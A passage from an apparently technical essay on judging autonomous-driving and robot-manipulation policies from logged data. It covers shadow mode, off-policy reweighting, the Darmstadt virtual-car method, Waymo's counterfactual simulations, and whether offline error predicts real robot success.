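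Small differences also add up once the policy is driving. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored several driving policies open-loop over four seconds, then let them drive in a simulator for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop scores predicted driving performance over four seconds, but the correlation fell rapidly over longer drives. One policy, DiffusionDriveV2, had a better open-loop score than its predecessor but did worse over eight seconds of driving. It scored 30 out of 100, compared with 43 for its predecessor and 91 for the human reference.

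The policies performed poorly partly because the simulator's images looked different from the ones they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues largely corrected for this, and attributed most of the remaining gap to training that rewards producing a good path on recorded data instead of driving well.

### Empty roads

Another objection is that most driving involves no negotiation with anyone. On an empty road, there is no one to react, so the developer needs only the policy, the road and the physics of the car to work out what would have happened.

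Most recorded driving is uneventful, and some policies handle empty roads very well. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that a policy trained by imitation drove alone on simulated roads for hours without a collision, including on routes that were not in its training data. The policy made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, each based on a view that its own earlier actions had produced. The author observed this by letting the policy drive, rather than from a log, and did not measure it systematically, but it suggests that errors don't have to accumulate.

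On an empty road with nobody in the car, the objection therefore holds for two of the three missing things, but not for the car's own drift. It also does little for a safety case, because even a billion miles on empty roads wouldn't show whether a policy can merge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such miles "low value" because they don't test how a policy deals with other people.

Developers can give the eventful moments more weight. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) run a driving network several times on the same input, randomly switching off different parts each time, and use the spread of its outputs to measure uncertainty. They then give errors more weight where the network is uncertain. In simulation, this improved the metric's correlation with the network's driving performance by more than 13% over earlier metrics. But the metric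 still compares the policy's action with the expert's in situations that the expert's driving led to.

### Humans who did what the policy proposed

The best objection is to the third premise. Nobody observed what would have followed the policy's action in this drive, but a fleet of a million cars records a great many similar situations. In some of them, a human presumably did what the policy proposed. Thousands of drivers must have braked a second late for an obstacle 75 metres away, and the developer can look up what happened to them.

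Finding human drivers in the log who did what the policy proposed can work well for common manoeuvres, and reweighting methods use such matches to try to fill in the missing response. These methods require positivity, meaning that the action must have had some chance of occurring in the data. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) describes this requirement as an important limitation of testing software with existing logs. If a policy stops abruptly on a clear motorway because of a shadow, the fleet's logs may contain no human driver who did the same. Matches also become scarcer as the sequence gets longer, since a driver who matched the policy's first action may not have matched the next fifty.

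Even when the log has many cases where human drivers did what the policy would have done, the drivers may have had reasons that the policy lacks. Suppose 1,000 drivers braked a second late for a stationary car. 950 of them saw that the car was about to pull away, and it did. The other 50 were distracted, and 40 of them crashed. Late braking appears to cause a crash 4% of the time. But a policy that brakes late because it detects the car late will do so even when the car isn't about to move, and in those cases the crash rate was 80%.

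A developer can correct for this if the log records what the drivers noticed, such as the stationary car's indicator or its wheels starting to turn, but logs often omit these cues. The driver may have recognised an obstacle as a plastic bag, or seen a pedestrian wave her through, and the log would show only that she braked late and that the outcome was safe.

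## Two ways to fill in the missing response: reweighting and simulation

A developer has to estimate what would have followed the policy's action. In reweighting, the developer finds logged drives in which the operator happened to do what the policy proposed and counts them more heavily. In simulation, the developer rebuilds the recorded scene in a simulator and lets the policy drive from there. Simulated outcomes come from a model, but the developer can produce as many as needed, whereas reweighting uses only outcomes that really happened and soon runs short of them.

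### Reweighting real drives

Statisticians call reweighting of this kind off-policy evaluation, because it estimates how one policy would perform from records of another one at work. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 motorway merges with a lorry nearby. The human drivers pulled in ahead of the lorry 10% of the time and behind it 90% of the time. In the same situations, the silent policy would have pulled in ahead 40% of the time and behind 60%. The developer gives each logged merge an importance weight,

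*w* = π(*b* | *s*) / μ(*b* | *s*)

where *b* is the action the driver took in state *s*, π is the probability that the policy would have taken it, and μ is the probability that a driver would. A merge ahead of the lorry gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and a merge behind it gets 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

Say that someone had to brake hard in 5 of the 100 merges ahead and in 9 of the 900 merges behind. The human drivers' rate is 14 in 1,000, or 1.4%. The estimate for the policy is

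(5 × 4 + 9 × 0.67) / 1,000 = 2.6%

The weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², is 500 here, so the 1,000 human merges give about as much precision as 500 merges by the policy itself. If the policy always pulled in ahead, only 100 merges would count. If it did something that no driver in the log had done, such as stopping on the slip road, there would be nothing to reweight.

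The developer also needs to know μ. A website that picks adverts at random can log the probability of each pick. For human drivers, the developer has to estimate μ from what the car recorded about the situation, and the estimate goes wrong if drivers acted on something the car didn't record.

Suppose lorry drivers flashed their lights to invite the car in on 100 of the 1,000 merges. Of the 100 merges ahead, 90 followed an invitation and went smoothly. The other 10 were uninvited, and 5 of those made someone brake hard. The policy can't recognise the flash, so it would pull in ahead 40% of the time with or without an invitation. Its true rate of hard braking is then

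0.4 × 0.9 × 50% + 0.6 × 1% = 18.6%

which is seven times the reweighted estimate. Nothing in the log would warn the developer, because the log doesn't mention the lights.

### Why long drives defeat reweighting

A merge is a single choice, but a drive is a long series of them, and the weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for every decision in it. If the policy always picks one definite action, a logged drive counts only when the operator matched it every time. Suppose each decision matches with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability of 100 matches in a row is

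0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000002

or about 2 in 10 billion. A policy that makes ten decisions a second gets through 100 of them in ten seconds. A million cars, each driving for an hour a day, would record 360 million ten-second runs a day and would need about two weeks to produce one complete match. That match would probably come from an empty road.

The independence assumption exaggerates the problem, since a driver who agrees with the policy now will probably still agree a tenth of a second later. Developers can also count manoeuvres instead of individual commands. Ten choices, each with a 0.8 chance of matching, all match 11% of the time. But a category like "braked" groups gentle slowdowns with emergency stops, which lead to different outcomes. Some estimators weight each moment's outcome only by the decisions that came before it. This helps with the early seconds of a drive, but not with a crash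 at the end.

### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimator combines reweighting with a model that predicts outcomes. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the logged drives to correct it:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ *Q*(*s*ᵢ, π) + *w*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *Q*(*s*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)) ]

Here *r*ᵢ is the outcome of logged drive *i*, *Q*(*s*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) is the outcome the model predicts for the action the driver took, and *Q*(*s*ᵢ, π) is the outcome it predicts for the policy.

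Suppose the model predicts hard braking in 4% of merges ahead of a lorry and 1% of merges behind one. For the policy, it then predicts 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.2%. The log contains 5 cases of hard braking among the 100 merges ahead, one more than the 4 the model predicted. The extra case has a weight of 4, so it adds 4 / 1,000 = 0.4% and brings the estimate back to 2.6%.

The estimator is named for being right on average if either the model or the estimate of μ is right. When the model is good, the corrections are small and the estimate varies much less than it would with plain reweighting. It can't make up for the unrecorded lights, because the developer would build the model and estimate μ from the same incomplete log, and both would be wrong. And if no driver ever did what the policy proposed, there are no outcomes to correct the model with. On a long drive that is nearly always the case,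 so the estimate is little more than the model's prediction.

Random actions would solve the problem of hidden causes. If a computer decided by chance whether to pull in ahead, the lorry driver's lights could not influence the choice, and the developer would know μ exactly. Online shops do this in every A/B test, but on a road it would mean pulling in ahead of lorries at random, involving drivers who never agreed to take part. A developer could perhaps justify randomising between two clearly safe options, such as following distances of 2 and 2.2 seconds, but developers most need evidence about actions that might not be safe. Randomising would also no longer be shadow mode, since the computer would be choosing what the car does.

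### The Darmstadt method: a virtual car beside the real one

Developers who want to know about whole drives therefore turn mostly to simulation. In ordinary shadow mode, each new frame resets the policy to wherever the human has driven the car. In 2015, Wachenfeld and Winner at the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed a way around this called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation, which Wang later developed and implemented. The policy's commands move a virtual car through a computed copy of the scene, while a human or an older automated system drives the real car.

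In the earlier example, the policy would have braked for an obstacle one second later than the driver did. With the Darmstadt method, the virtual car continues at 20 m/s for that second, which leaves it 55 metres from the obstacle. The developer can then simulate the policy's response from there instead of guessing it. If the policy brakes only as hard as the driver did, the virtual car hits the obstacle.

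The real car's sensors measure distances from the real car, so the computer has to convert them. After four seconds, the real car is 19 metres from the obstacle and the virtual car is 10.5 metres further on, which leaves 8.5 metres. On a bend the computer also has to allow for the cars facing different ways:

*z*ᵥ = *R*(−*θ*ᵥ) [ *x*ᵣ + *R*(*θ*ᵣ) *z*ᵣ − *x*ᵥ ]

In this formula, *z*ᵣ is the object's position as seen from the real car, *z*ᵥ is its position as seen from the virtual car, *x* and *θ* are each car's position and heading, and *R* is a rotation.

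The conversion works for software that receives a list of objects and their positions. A policy that uses raw camera images would also need new images from the virtual car's viewpoint. The conversion also can't add anything that the real car didn't detect. If the human driver stayed behind a van and the virtual car overtook it, the virtual car would be driving on road that the van had hidden from the real sensors.

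The further the virtual car strays, the less the recorded scene applies to it, so its lifetime is limited. Wang treats this lifetime as a key parameter, along with the birth cycle, which is how often a new virtual car starts from the real car's current state.

Both settings affect what the test can find. The virtual collision in the example happens 4.9 seconds after the obstacle appears, so a virtual car that lasts three seconds never reaches it. A virtual car created half a second after the obstacle appears starts at 18.5 m/s, because the human has already been braking, and hits the obstacle at 2.3 m/s instead of 8.4 m/s. One created a full second after the obstacle appears stops safely, so the test misses the fault. If a new virtual car were created every second and each lasted six seconds, at least one would always start early enough and last long enough to reach the collision. But six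 virtual cars would then be running at once, which takes more computing power.

### Deciding which virtual moments matter

Disagreement is a poor trigger for this method. After four seconds in the example, the human and the policy are both braking at 3 m/s², so a comparator detects no disagreement. Wang instead uses triggers based on a criticality index, which measures how dangerous the virtual car's situation is.

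Wang, Popp and Winner (2022), in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, describe a metric that could do this job. It calculates how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid a collision and takes whichever is less. For braking behind an object, the necessary deceleration is

*D* = *D*ₒ + *v*² / (2*d*)

where *D*ₒ is the object's own deceleration, *v* is the speed at which the car is closing in and *d* is the gap. At four seconds the real car needs 8² / (2 × 19) = 1.7 m/s² and the virtual car needs 11² / (2 × 8.5) = 7.1 m/s². A threshold of 5 would pick out the virtual car and ignore the real one. On recorded motorway traffic, the metric had higher precision and recall than time to collision, the usual measure, which divides the gap by the closing speed.

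A trigger can also fire because the sensors reported something that wasn't there. *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations* (Winner, Xiong and Wang, 2021) deals with this after the drive, when the computer can use later measurements to correct earlier ones. If an object appears for three frames and the road is empty when the car gets there, the object was probably never real. A smoothing method corrects the positions and speeds of the remaining objects in the same way. The researchers then reassess the virtual car's safety in the corrected scene. They found that using later measurements greatly reduced the uncertainty about which objects existed.

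*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) tested the live part of the method on two simulated cases and one real one, and the triggers found critical scenarios. The later experiments with crossing pedestrians, described above, added several virtual cars with different starting states. These tests are good evidence that the method can run in a moving car and find dangerous moments, but there are too few to show how often it would miss one or report a danger that didn't exist.

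The conversion changes the viewpoint but still assumes that everyone else would have moved as they did around the real car. This is harmless for a parked lorry. But a pedestrian who stepped out after seeing the real car slow down would, in the computed scene, step out in front of a virtual car that had not slowed.

### Passive HAD: giving the other drivers intentions

A second German project tried to simulate those reactions. Passive HAD (for "highly automated driving") starts from the same idea of silent software in customers' cars. Koenig and colleagues describe four steps in their 2017 paper:

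1. The computer combines the sensor data into a reconstruction of the scene and adds what the sensors measured in the following seconds.
2. It uses those later seconds to work out what each surrounding driver intended. If a van changed lanes two seconds later, its driver was presumably already planning to.
3. The real scene becomes the starting point of a simulation. The silent software drives its own car, and the surrounding drivers pursue their intentions while reacting to it.
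4. The developer checks the result for mistakes and counts the distance the software drove safely.

The second step cleverly uses hindsight, because the simulation can look up what a van did next, which software on the road has to predict. However, an intention can depend on what the other cars did. The van's driver may have decided to change lanes only when the human driver left a gap.

Koenig, Witzlsperger and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of HAD validation and passive HAD*, add that the simulation uses a driver model matched to each driver in the surrounding traffic, so someone who drives cautiously in the recording should also do so in the simulation. This is better than giving every driver the same average behaviour, but a recording of calm driving contains little information about how someone would behave in an emergency.

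The earlier example of a silent policy that proposes joining a motorway 20 metres ahead of a faster lorry shows how much this matters. In the recording, the lorry driver held a steady speed throughout. All four of these drivers fit that recording equally well:

| Reaction time | Braking | Smallest gap to the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 m/s² | 7.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 2 m/s² | 3.8 m |
| 2 seconds | 1 m/s² | 1.8 m |
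| 3 seconds | 1 m/s² | Collision after 4.3 seconds |

The lorry driver never had to brake, so the log doesn't show how quickly or how hard he would have braked. The developer has to use figures from other drivers instead, and whether the policy passes depends on those figures.

The 2017 paper presents results for identifying intentions and assessing criticality, which cover parts of the second and fourth steps. It presents no results on how closely the simulated reactions match real ones. König (2022) developed the idea in a doctoral thesis in cooperation with BMW, *Absicherung hochautomatisierten Fahrens durch passiven virtuellen Dauerlauftest* (roughly, "validating highly automated driving through a passive virtual endurance test"). The aim was to prove safety statistically from a fraction of the billions of kilometres that ordinary drivers cover each year.

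### Waymo's what-if simulations

Waymo has published more detailed results from its simulations of what would have happened without a takeover. The simulations start from supervised driving instead of shadow mode, but the problem is the same after the takeover.

According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Waymo gives the software the car's position and motion just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulates where the software would have driven over the next few seconds. A computer checks whether this path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. If it does, Waymo replaces that person's recorded movements with a model of how humans avoid collisions. When events depart from what the person would have expected, the model reacts after a set response time and within the limits of human braking and steering.

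Waymo illustrates this with a car that starts slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The supervisor takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind never slows. In the simulation, the software does slow the car, and the car behind repeats its recorded motion and drives straight through it. When the model controls the car behind instead, that car brakes.

The order of these steps probably makes the results slightly too favourable. Because the reaction model runs only when the recorded paths overlap, it can remove collisions from the count but rarely add any. If a driver behind would have swerved round the slowing car and hit a cyclist, the recorded paths might never overlap, so the model would not run and the swerve would not be simulated.

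Over 6.1 million miles in and around Phoenix with a supervisor on board, and 65,000 without one, Waymo counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The two kinds of evidence cover different crashes:

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
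| Other | 2 | 4 |

A supervisor can do little about a car approaching from behind. In 8 of the 14 real rear-end contacts, the Waymo car was standing still. At junctions the supervisor usually has time to step in, so Waymo's figures for angled crashes come almost entirely from simulation, as do five of its eight most severe contacts.

Waymo calibrated its reaction models on real human collisions and near-collisions, which are better evidence than calm driving. But the models were deterministic, so each situation produced only one response. Suppose that, in the merge described above, 90% of lorry drivers would brake in time and 10% would react after three seconds. Simulating only a typical driver would show no collision, while sampling from all the drivers would show a 10% risk. Waymo acknowledges that probabilistic methods can capture this range and says it chose the simpler approach for transparency.

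In 2021 Waymo researchers also put the software into reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of them and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit it from behind.

These crashes involved no silent software and left no sensor logs, so the reconstruction had to rely on police records and physical evidence. The developer can check it in a way that a shadow log usually doesn't allow, by simulating the original human driver, which should reproduce the crash as it happened. This tests the reconstructed speeds and positions, but not how the people involved would have responded to a car that behaved differently.

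### Generating what the cameras would have seen

The methods so far mostly move cars around as boxes on a map. Software that drives directly from camera images needs images of the scene from wherever its own actions have taken it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* produces these from recordings with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in space, fits them to the recorded images, and renders the scene from a new position.

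Rendering is slow, so the computer prepares the images before any policy takes the test. It picks points around where the human driver was after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side in steps of half a metre, and at 5-metre intervals along the road. The test then has two stages. The policy plans four seconds from the real image, and a simulator moves the car along that plan. Then the policy plans again from each of the artificial images, and the score for each one counts according to how near it lies to the place where the first plan ended:

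*w* = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

With the default *σ*² of 0.1 and distances in metres, a plan that ends 0.1 metres from one prepared viewpoint and 0.4 metres from another gives those viewpoints 68% and 32% of the weight. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages, so a policy that starts well but can't recover from a small deviation gets a low score.

The first image and the human's route are real. The artificial views are reconstructions, and a car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controls the surrounding vehicles. Pedestrians keep to their recorded paths and don't react.

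The researchers checked the method by scoring 83 planners with it and then letting the same planners drive for eight seconds in the nuPlan simulator. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 when the method used only its first stage, so the second stage does help to rank planners. But nuPlan gave these planners the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the comparison didn't test whether the artificial images were realistic enough. Both simulators also use the Intelligent Driver Model for reacting vehicles, so if real drivers behave differently, both are wrong in the same way and still agree.

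Other tools render new images as the drive proceeds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes AlpaSim, which uses neural rendering to give the policy realistic sensor data in a fully closed loop. Reconstruction gets harder as the car moves away from the recorded route, because the cameras did not record areas such as the far side of a van or the street around a corner.

A learned world model can generate the missing response. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates both camera and lidar data and can continue a recorded scene after a different driving action. This is almost what a developer with a shadow log wants, but only the beginning of the scene is observed. The model generates everything after the changed action, including the street around the corner and the behaviour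 of the other drivers.

Waymo wrote in August that the surrounding traffic in its closed-loop simulation "will react naturally", but did not say how it measures this. Realistic images are weak evidence of natural reactions, because a generated lorry can look perfect in every frame and still brake a second earlier than a real driver would have.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tests the reactions more directly. It compares real crashes with those generated by CrashSim, a method it presents for testing driving software. In real crashes, drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. CrashSim's simulated drivers do too, while those from two competing methods, LD-scene and Strive, mostly keep accelerating into the car under test. The study also compares reaction times and how hard drivers brake. It divides a crash into four stages (forming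 an intention, noticing the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding) and finds that CrashSim matches the share of time real crashes spend in each stage more closely than the other methods do.

This is the most relevant kind of check, because if other drivers in a test accelerate into the car, the policy's crash count will include crashes that real people would have avoided. But it compares whole populations, so CrashSim could reproduce the spread of human reaction times exactly and still be wrong about the lorry driver in a particular clip. Such an error matters more when judging a single clip than when estimating a crash rate over thousands. The comparison also covers only events that ended in a crash, so it doesn't show how often a driver in the same situation would have avoided one.

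### Is the argument circular?

Critics can object that when a simulation uses a model to supply the lorry driver's unknown response, someone still has to show that the model is right. The obvious evidence is the same logs, in which no lorry driver ever responded to the policy.

| Method | Where other people's behaviour comes from | What researchers compared or calibrated it with |
|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt | Recorded paths | A few simulated and real test cases |
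| Passive HAD | Driver models matched to the recording | Tests of intention recognition |
| Waymo's what-if simulation | Recorded paths, then a reaction model | Real collisions and near-collisions |
| Pseudo-simulation | A car-following formula | Another simulator |
| CrashSim | A generator of crash behaviour | Patterns in real crashes |

Testing the model on held-back logs doesn't show whether it can predict how people would respond to this policy. A developer might build the model on 80% of the drives and test it on the rest, which would show whether it had merely memorised its examples. But all four lorry drivers in the earlier table would pass, because the held-back drives contain the same calm motorway traffic. A high score would show only that the model is good at predicting what people do around human drivers.

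Mixing physical and virtual testing, as *VP-AutoTest* (2025) does, doesn't remove the problem if the other drivers are simulated. Suppose the software turns across the path of a simulated oncoming car. If the simulated driver yields, the software passes, but it might fail with a driver who is less willing to yield.

Engineers usually respond by validating a simulator piece by piece. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) requires developers to validate virtual models against their physical counterparts before virtual tests replace physical ones. This works well for brakes and tyres, since a developer can stop a real car on a test track and compare the distances. A model of the lorry driver is harder to validate, because nobody can recreate his state of mind that morning on a test track. Wagner, Groh and colleagues write that simulations can't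 be validated as a whole, so simulation alone can't prove safety. They propose a method for verifying the use of simulation within a wider assessment.

It is also hard to say how accurate a simulator needs to be. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, find that the field lacks rigorous ways to measure a simulator's fidelity and to translate it into safety risk. The problem is worse for rare events. Suppose a policy would really crash in one merge out of 100,000, and the simulator gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time. A run of 100,000 merges then produces about 100 false crashes and one real crash that the developer has to find among them, so the simulator is useless for estimating the crash rate.

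The objection is strongest against simulators whose behaviour models come only from the shadow logs. Waymo's reaction models and the CrashSim comparison use outside evidence of how real people responded in real emergencies, so the argument is no longer strictly circular. It still depends on people responding to an automated car as they would to a human driver who did the same thing. That assumption seems reasonable for emergency braking, which leaves little time for thought. It is more doubtful when drivers negotiate at a junction, where some may push in because they expect an automated car to give way.

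How much the reactions matter also depends on what the developer wants to know. *NAVSIM* reports that the correlation between its score and driving performance in closed-loop tests hardly changed when reacting vehicles replaced replayed ones. A crude traffic model may therefore be enough to tell which of two planners is better on average, but it can't show whether a policy can merge ahead of a lorry.

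For individual clips, the developer can vary the assumption and see whether the verdict changes. If the car in the lorry example joined 30 metres ahead instead of 20, the gap would never fall below 5.5 metres, even if the lorry driver didn't react at all. The policy avoids a collision there in every row of the table, so an error in the model doesn't change the verdict. At 20 metres the verdict depends on the driver's reaction, so the result should be reported as a range. Sorting a shadow archive this way leaves fewer clips that simulation can't settle, and most of them will involve other people.

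For those clips, the best test of a simulator is to compare its predictions with what later happens on the road. The developer uses shadow logs to predict how often other drivers will brake hard when the policy merges, then lets the policy merge under supervision and counts how often they do. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a more limited check of this kind. Waymo reviewed the simulated collisions that followed takeovers on real roads to confirm that its set of more than 13,000 test scenarios covered the problems its cars were meeting. This tested the choice of scenarios rather than the reactions within them. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company doesn't believe that either simulation or actual driving can provide enough information alone. A developer who has only shadow logs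 can simulate the merges but has no real merges by the policy to compare them with.

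## Shadow mode on robot arms and other machines

Shadow mode suits cars because people drive them anyway. A policy can run silently only while someone is using the same machine for the same task, and few people do housework by controlling a robot arm.

Both actions have to be for the same machine because the comparator can only compare actions in the same units. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) control an arm with seven numbers at a time: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A cook whisking eggs doesn't produce these numbers, and a five-fingered hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't.

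That leaves mainly teleoperators, people who control a robot remotely. They work through the robot's body, but they may not share its sensors. An operator standing beside the robot can see a spoon behind a cup that blocks the camera. The log would then count a disagreement against a policy that could not see the spoon. In their simulated tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues showed operators the same front or shoulder views that the image-based policies received.

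Teleoperators are also scarce. Car owners supply driving for free, but a developer usually has to pay for every hour of teleoperation. In the Google DeepMind report *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained their policies on demonstrations that teleoperators recorded over 12 months with a fleet of two-armed robots.

Warehouses use many robots, but people control them only occasionally. Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop* describes a system that has made nearly two billion picks. It calls on a remote worker, known as a crew chief, only when its software gets stuck, so comparing a new version with crew chiefs would cover only the difficult picks. The new version could run silently behind the old one on the remaining picks, as in cars, but the company's newer models sometimes don't run on its seven-year-old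 hardware.

### A grasp that misses by two millimetres

A robot arm's log also goes out of date faster than a car's. In this illustrative example, a teleoperator picks up a cube 40 mm wide with a gripper that opens to 50 mm. If the gripper comes down off-centre by a distance *e*, its fingers pass either side of the cube only when

|*e*| < (50 − 40) / 2 = 5 mm

The arm receives 20 commands a second. During the last half second before the fingertips reach the top of the cube, the operator sends ten commands, each moving the gripper 5 mm straight down. Each of the silent policy's commands would also move it 0.7 mm to the left. If the arm carried out all ten, the gripper would end up 7 mm off-centre, and one finger would land on top of the cube, overlapping its edge by 2 mm.

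In the log, the operator's gripper closes round the cube and lifts it. The policy then receives images of a cube between the fingers, and for the next three and a half seconds it proposes the same lift as the operator. Its average sideways error over the whole four seconds is 0.09 mm per command. A drift of 0.4 mm per command would have looked much the same in the log, but it would have added up to only 4 mm, so the gripper would have fitted round the cube and the closing fingers would have nudged it back to the centre.

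A developer could calculate a stopping distance for the braking car described earlier from its speed, but what happens after the finger lands on the cube depends on friction, the cube's weight and how hard the arm pushes. The cube might tip over, shoot off the table or stay put while the arm stalls. The policy might also have noticed the drift through a wrist camera and corrected it in time. Either way, about a second after the first difference, the log shows a cube in the air that the policy may never have picked up.

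Real commands are this sensitive too. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) took a recorded demonstration of a real arm picking up a drinks can and replayed it in simulation. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm strayed slightly from the recorded motion and missed the can. After they tuned the settings, the arm picked up the can using the same commands.

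Shadow mode is easier in some ways with a robot arm than on the road. A silent run can't show how the world would have responded to the policy's actions, but when the arm is handling a cube, that response is mostly physics unless people are nearby. Small deviations also matter little while the gripper moves through empty air. A silent run can still test whether the software detects the cube before anything touches it, for the same reason it can test pedestrian detection.

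### Offline error and success at the task

As in most of the driving studies, researchers have scored robot-arm policies on recordings and checked how well the error predicts success.

Mandlekar and colleagues saved many versions of each policy during training. They ran each version 50 times on its simulated task, then compared the most successful one with the one that had the lowest validation loss, the usual error score on demonstrations kept out of training. The version with the lowest validation loss succeeded 10% to 100% less often than the most successful one.

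In one experiment, 30% of the demonstrations were held back for validation, to see whether more validation data would help. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, the best version of the policy succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the version with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On a task in which two arms pass a hammer, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The loss typically reached its minimum early in training, while the success rate kept rising long afterwards.

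Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether policies with lower error on recorded demonstrations succeed more often on a real robot, using a cheap arm that had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured the error of 82 trained versions on 25 other demonstrations, and ran 930 attempts on the robot. Within each kind, versions with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of demonstrations alone could explain this relationship. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success.

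The policy with the lowest error, a version of the Diffusion Policy method, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Its error was measured over a shorter stretch of future motion than some of the others', which gives it an advantage in the comparison but doesn't explain the failures. In 96% of attempts, the arm never left its resting position.

Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this fault, because the human in them always starts moving. A policy even gets slight credit for staying still, since people pause before they begin. The fault resembles the inertia problem in driving. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

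Two other policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, allow a fairer comparison because their errors cover the same length of motion. These are their results after training on 200 demonstrations:

| Policy | Error | Success in all attempts | Success once the arm moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.98 | 38% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 5.11 | 73% | 73% |

The errors correctly suggest that the two are about equally good at the task itself, and miss that SmolVLA often fails to begin.

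Cowling proposes a simple test for this, which is to give the policy the images from before the demonstrator moves and check whether its commands would move the arm within a second. A shadow log would contain such images from every time a teleoperator began a task, recorded in the real lighting. Cowling's robot worked in dimmer light than the demonstrations were recorded in, and when he brightened the room, the same Diffusion Policy versions started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2. A silent run in the dim room might have exposed that weakness, which the demonstrations could not have done because they were recorded in brighter light.

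Another remedy is to score only the moments that decide the outcome. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, point out that an arm can carry a bottle along many equally good paths, so differences in path inflate the average error and obscure a bad grasp. In the cube example, the decisive half second is an eighth of the recording. The researchers had an AI model watch each demonstration and mark the grasps, insertions and fine alignments. They count error only in those intervals and allow for small differences in timing.

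For 27 policies on simulated tasks, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.87 with the new score, compared with −0.61 with the ordinary one. The ordinary score did worst on five policies that differed only in their amount of training data, ranking them nearly backwards with a correlation of +0.90, while the new score reached −0.70. Tests on a real arm gave broadly similar results. Huang and colleagues don't offer the score as a replacement for trying policies on a robot. It would presumably miss an arm that never starts, because the marked moments come later.

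### Simulators and world models

Li and colleagues compared action error with simulation as predictors of real success. They took six policies trained on real data and built simulated versions of three tasks for a Google robot, pasting photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and matching the colours of the arm. This is how well each predictor correlated with the real success rates, where 1 is perfect:

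| Predictor | Pick up a can | Move one object near another | Open or close a drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Simulation | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

They also measured how serious the ranking mistakes were. For each policy, they took the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the predictor had wrongly ranked above or below it. The average was 37.5 percentage points for action error and 5.6 for simulation. The comparison covers only six policies, but the gap between the two predictors is large and appears in all three tasks.

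The simulator needed careful tuning, however. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded in simulation until the researchers adjusted the simulated arm's colour, and then it succeeded up to 29% of the time. They later wrapped the real arm in gift paper and confirmed that this policy was unusually sensitive to the arm's appearance.

Later studies found the same pattern with more exceptions. In *AutoEval* (2025), policies with lower action error tended to do worse on the real robot. Li and colleagues' simulator predicted real performance better, but not reliably. For example, one policy was good at putting a toy eggplant in a real sink but did very poorly at the same task in simulation. *X2Real* (2026) compared one policy's success on a set of tasks in a simulator and on a real robot. The correlation was 0.96 for general tasks and fell to 0.74 when the comparison included three precision tasks.

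A learned world model removes the need to build each scene by hand. Choromanski and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after a given series of arm movements. The policy chooses its next movements based on the generated images, the model generates the resulting images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the robot in the video completed the task.

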